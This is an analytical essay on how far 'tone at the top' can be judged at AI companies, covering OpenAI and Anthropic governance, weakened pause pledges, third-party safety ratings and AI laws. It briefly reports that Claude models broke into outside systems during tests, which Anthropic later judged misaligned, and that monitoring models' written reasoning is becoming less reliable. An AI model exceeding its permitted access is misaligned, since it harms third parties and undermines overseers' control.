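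In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) goes further than most executives by writing that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also admits that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, is becoming less reliable.

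But the essay, published three days after GPT-6 Astra shipped, also says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that a second OpenAI post, published the same day, reported that researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. Pachocki's position is consistent if one believes that a single company cannot slow the race by stopping. He promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he names no test result that would trigger this, so the company decides when it is needed.

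Such acts may also reflect pressure from staff rather than what leaders believe. Top researchers are so scarce that they can bargain with their employers, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they pushed the company away from resisting regulation. If they are right, employees set some of the tone at OpenAI. A leader who delays a model to keep staff happy has still delayed it, but might not do so again once researchers are easier to replace.

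### Who can undo the safeguards

Structures and pledges can be costly signals of commitment, but only if they are hard to reverse and have cost something to keep.

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full formal control of the company, used its strongest power and fired Sam Altman as CEO. It reversed the decision within days under the threat that the company would fall apart. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the directors of the business. This gives the two states grounds to object if OpenAI loosens the arrangement. However, the boards of the nonprofit and the business initially had nearly the same members, including Altman, and the terms do not remove the pressure that made the board back down in 2023.

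OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Leike left, with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) reports that he left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The change made the committee more independent and required little sacrifice from the company. The 2025 terms let the committee halt a release. The test would be for the committee to refuse a launch that the executives wanted, and the delays of 2026 are not an example of this. *Path to Astra* presents the pause as the company's own decision and never mentions the committee.

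Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees were originally to elect one of five directors, then two, then three. They can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public. The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. One founder, Dario Amodei, is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

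Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. By those figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and cast just over half the votes, so outside investors cannot remove them for slowing down or speeding up. The founders' special share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

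Anthropic's founders gave up some control, since the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the board. How much they gave up depends on whether the trustees could prevail in a dispute with them. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the worry that the Trust's governing agreement might leave it without real power, even if nobody had intended that. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. When Anthropic filed, one of the five trustee seats was empty, and the four trustees came from a health charity, a security think tank, central banking and physics. The trustees have appointed directors, but no dispute between them and the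 founders has become public, so the Trust has not had a test like OpenAI's.

### Pledges to pause

A company that promises to stop gives up nothing unless it later reaches the danger it described and has to stop while its rivals carry on.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. He also objects to a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic added alongside the policy, which he says has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

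Anthropic could withdraw its own pledge, so the pledge could do little to constrain leaders who changed their minds. Rewriting a promise in public is more honest than keeping the words and ignoring them, but the old promise is no longer evidence of what Anthropic will do.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

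Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the plan. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators whatever others do, and will slow down only if others do too. The argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. But every company in the race can make that argument, and a company that supports a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others agree to it.

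### Critics of Anthropic's share sale

Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, its own leaders faced similar accusations.

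On the day of the sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September, warning that it was reckless of the company to keep developing advanced AI. His objection was mainly to the company's strategy. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed." Adler was relaying other people's opinions of a company he has not worked for, and he co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. Their account is more relevant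 to tone at the top, though it suggests that hiring diluted the culture at least as much as it suggests that the leaders changed.

A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision and wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Amodei's answer to Calvin in October had been more useful, because he listed things the company had done at a commercial cost. These included delaying its Mythos model, blocking many biological requests, refusing to sell to companies based in China, clashing with the Pentagon, and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Anthropic had also put 5% of its shares, worth about $88 billion at the first day's closing price, into a public benefit fund.

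Mowshowitz accepts that these acts were expensive but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little choice. The fund shows that the leaders will part with money, which is admirable but does not show that they would give up a lead over rivals. The Mythos delay comes closer to showing that, which is what critics want to know, because Anthropic held back a product it could have sold.

Calvin's own list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, which Amodei calls ordinary business, and a lapse in candour. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and its own *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned.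 Amodei concedes that the company could have handled the letter better.

Curi reports that several of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. They had more to lose than a critic who has already left. How the company treats them in their next appraisal or promotion decision will be better evidence of its leaders' attitude than anything a spokesperson says.

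## Ratings and laws that judge AI company leadership, and how far the auditing model fits

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has applied the auditors' idea to AI developers. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could adopt practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance, such as internal audit and a board committee on risk. They include culture because people several levels below senior management also create and notice risks. All aspects of that culture, they write, are "ultimately driven by the 'tone at the top'."

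They support this with a definition from the accounting literature and do not measure the effect. They describe tone mainly as what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety, while COSO also looks at whether a company corrects breaches. The narrower version is easier to score from documents, and SaferAI later scored it that way.

### Scoring tone from a document

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues. Criterion 4.5.1 is "The company has a strong tone from the top." A company meets it if its framework "includes language that makes clear the company has a strong commitment" to managing the risks of its models. One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed all the scores. A score of 10% means the framework barely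 acknowledges a criterion, 25% means it addresses it partially, and 50% means it addresses it moderately with important gaps.

| Score for tone | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |

SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Meta scored low because it promises in its framework to release models "responsibly" but does not explain how it will manage specific risks.

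Tone hardly affects a company's overall result. It makes up a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. That makes tone worth 1/120 of the total, so a company that went from 0% to 100% on it would gain less than one percentage point overall. That seems too little if tone drives the whole culture, but it is about right for a criterion that a company could quickly meet with well-written statements.

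### Two verdicts on xAI

Elon Musk's xAI got the same score as Anthropic for tone, and Stelling and colleagues quote three statements from xAI's framework to support its score. In one, xAI says it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. In the other two, it warns that AI could help bad actors and notes that loss of control is a prominent public worry. Only the first is about xAI's own attitude, and none commits a leader to do anything.

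Anthropic earned its 50% partly by describing its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) had earlier scored xAI on the same criteria, giving it 25% for tone and 50% for involving external auditors. In August 2025 xAI revised its framework, replacing "would" with "may" in several places and removing a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the later study, its score for external auditors fell to 10%, but its score for tone doubled. xAI had also released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, although its framework promised to share test results.

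The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a very different verdict. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, news reports, outside tests of the models and answers to a survey. A panel of seven academics and governance experts then graded the companies in six areas. For governance and accountability, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

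The four governance indicators cover a company's legal structure, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how it has treated people who raised concerns. The last indicator comes closest to measuring tone at the top, because its evidence includes leaders' behaviour and past incidents. At Meta, for example, reviewers thought the whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that bars a former employee from criticizing the company.

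The two assessments of xAI disagree less than its scores for tone suggest. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI only 16% for governance overall, against 49% for Anthropic. The assessments conflict on culture, where Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 58%, second only to Anthropic's 63%. Much of that came from a 75% for speak-up culture, based on whistleblower protections promised in xAI's framework. But the institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

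SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both acknowledge limits in their ratings. SaferAI rates companies' frameworks as written, so it may overrate a company that does less than it promises and underrate one that does more than it publishes. The Future of Life Institute must also assume that official reports are truthful, and says that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. xAI did not return the institute's survey, so its F may partly reflect the missing response. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets reviewers weigh the indicators as they like, which makes it hard to trace how they arrived at an F. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can see that little supports xAI's 50%.

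The institute's own views also affect the index. Two of the index's 37 indicators, both outside the governance area, cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still take safety seriously.

xAI's overall grade fell from a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to an F in the summer 2026 edition, which the Future of Life Institute still listed as its latest in early December 2026. The company now goes by SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores for tone may have changed.

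### Leaders' rhetoric and their companies' lobbying

The index's most relevant finding on tone is that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." If so, any score based on a framework's wording is weak evidence of safety practice.

Much of the evidence concerns lobbying. The reviewers say OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill SB 53, reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month and had links to the political group Leading the Future. They contrast the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's "largely uncooperative" stance on policy. Musk personally supported an earlier California bill, while xAI stayed largely silent on most policy questions.

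Lobbying is better evidence than a speech because it costs money and can change what a company has to do. But someone who cares about safety may oppose a particular bill because they think it is badly written. In the Google example, it is also unclear whose tone the reviewers are judging. Hassabis runs a subsidiary, and Google's lobbying may reflect the priorities of Google's leaders more than his.

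Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) leads with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic, which has the best grade in the index, is therefore among the companies the panel accuses of "moving the goalposts".

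### What laws and standards ask of leaders

Five sets of rules bear on leadership at AI companies: two state laws, a voluntary code tied to a binding EU law, and two voluntary standards.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What a company must show | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | A safety framework, clear responsibilities and steps to promote a healthy risk culture | The EU's AI Office | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
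| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A published safety framework that covers internal governance, and compliance with it | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
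| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Nothing, though it advises executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Nobody | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | That top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and supports the system | A certification body that the company pays | Loss of the certificate |

Of these, only the EU Code expressly mentions tone from the top. Its measure on healthy risk culture gives examples of what indicates such a culture, including leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, and pay and promotion that discourage excessive risk-taking. Other examples are anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. An inspector could learn much more from those surveys and reports than from a framework's wording. These are only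 examples, though, so a company can satisfy the measure in other ways.

SB 53 affects what leaders know, though it does not mention tone. A large developer must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it. This system resembles the complaint channel the Treadway Commission wanted, and makes it harder for a chief executive to claim later that they did not know.

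A developer also breaks SB 53 if it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A commitment such as "We may consider pausing" is almost impossible to violate, so the law may reward companies for the vague wording that lowers their SaferAI scores. The maximum fine is tiny for companies that sign computing deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the main consequence of a violation would probably be embarrassment.

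The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports that New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act's terms resemble California's, with higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to the institute.

The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, advises organizations to build a "safety-first mindset", but a company can ignore it without consequence. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, adds an outside auditor. But the auditor certifies the company's management system, and a company can follow an orderly process and still approve a dangerous model. SB 53 can give voluntary standards some legal force because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. If a company promises in its framework to follow a standard,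 breaking that promise may violate the law.

### Where auditing is a poor guide

An auditor can check suspect accounts against accepted accounting rules, but there is no agreed limit on how much risk an AI company may impose on the public. Campos and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They think regulators should set such a limit for AI through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own until then. Every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25% for setting a limit.

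An auditor can still hold a company to its own limit. Accounting works partly this way. Under COSO, management chooses many of its own controls, which are then tested to see whether they operate. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a score of 60% on a hacking test triggers a specified level of security. An auditor could check the score, the date and the security without judging how much risk is acceptable. But a company that set a reckless limit and kept to it would pass, and the company can also move the limit. Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a rule.

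Intent also differs. A finance chief who invents sales knows the rule and hides the breach, but an AI executive may race competitors openly, sincerely believing that this is safer. Checking for dishonesty will not show whether that belief is wrong.

However, sincerity matters less to an auditor than this objection assumes. Controls exist partly because honest people under pressure persuade themselves that an exception is justified. The chief executive in the Treadway Commission's example began by extending shipping hours, which was legal. An auditor can ask whether the belief in winning the race has led leaders to skip a test or overrule a reviewer, and whether they told the board. Governments and the public should decide whether a company should be in the race at all, and nobody should treat a good score for tone as an answer to that question.

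The gap in access is larger. A financial auditor can demand invoices and interview staff, and executives face penalties for certifying false accounts. AI raters mostly read what companies choose to publish. Outside testers get access to models, but the Future of Life Institute notes that being paid by developers limits the testers' independence. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but US law sets rules for those auditors' independence and gives the PCAOB power to inspect their work. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

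New laws may narrow this gap. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or comply with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives published commitments some of the force of published financial accounts, but no executive has to sign them personally. Companies have also begun to invite auditors in. Before revising its framework in 2026, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show whether the right people signed a release decision, but not whether the decision was safe.

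The hardest difference to overcome is that auditing can learn from past failures. False financial accounts usually come to light eventually, and investigators can then study what the company's leaders did, as the Treadway Commission's staff did. With AI, it would be too dangerous to wait for several catastrophes to learn which kinds of leadership precede them.

Auditors can report a material weakness before any misstatement has occurred, and AI companies can likewise learn from near misses and drills before a disaster. NVIDIA's framework promises regular safety drills, and aviation has long relied on a "just culture" in which people can report mistakes without retaliation. The comparison with auditing holds for small failures. But auditors judge which weaknesses are serious by drawing on decades of discovered frauds, and even with that record researchers have struggled to isolate the effect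 of tone. An AI assessor who calls a company's leadership safe has no comparable history to check that judgement against.

### Management override at AI companies

Management override is the part of the auditing model that applies best to AI companies, because an assessor can look for it without deciding how much risk is acceptable or what leaders sincerely believe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews test results and recommends what the company should do. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can "make decisions without the SAG's participation." The Future of Life Institute calls on OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group.

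One argument for keeping that power is that someone has to make the final decision, and a committee of employees with an absolute veto might block a release for poor reasons and answer to nobody. OpenAI's board can also reverse the executives' decisions. An auditor would probably accept the power to override if leaders gave a written reason each time and promptly reported each override to directors independent of the chief executive. A record of how often leaders had overruled the group, and why, would be better evidence of their tone than any statement in a safety framework.

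The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of its executives. Under the framework that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approved decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw compliance with the policy. Campos and colleagues advise against combining those roles, because the person who checks a risky decision should not also have made it. Anthropic's framework addressed part of this conflict by sending complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

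### What Sarbanes-Oxley reaches at Anthropic

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its chief executive and finance chief can now go to prison if they knowingly certify a false financial report. The company needs an audit committee of independent directors, with a channel for complaints about accounting. The Act also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud. Under the SEC's usual rule for newly public companies, management's assessment of internal controls and the auditor's opinion on them are first due with the second annual report. If Anthropic's financial year follows the calendar, that will be in early 2028.

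Those controls concern financial reporting. The Act does not require Anthropic to test a model for dangerous abilities, follow its safety framework or give anyone the power to stop a release. If Anthropic's leaders released a model over the Responsible Scaling Officer's written objection, that would be management override of a safety control. It would not by itself be a material weakness, because the accounts could still be accurate.

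Sarbanes-Oxley could still matter if Anthropic misdescribed what it had done, because the executives' certificate covers the whole report, including statements about risk. If Anthropic stated in the report that it never releases a model over the officer's objection, and the two executives knew that it just had, they could be certifying a materially false statement. The financial auditor might also be concerned, because people who override one control may override others. But if Anthropic accurately disclosed that it releases models over such objections, the certificate would be true, and the Act would give nobody a reason to stop the next release.
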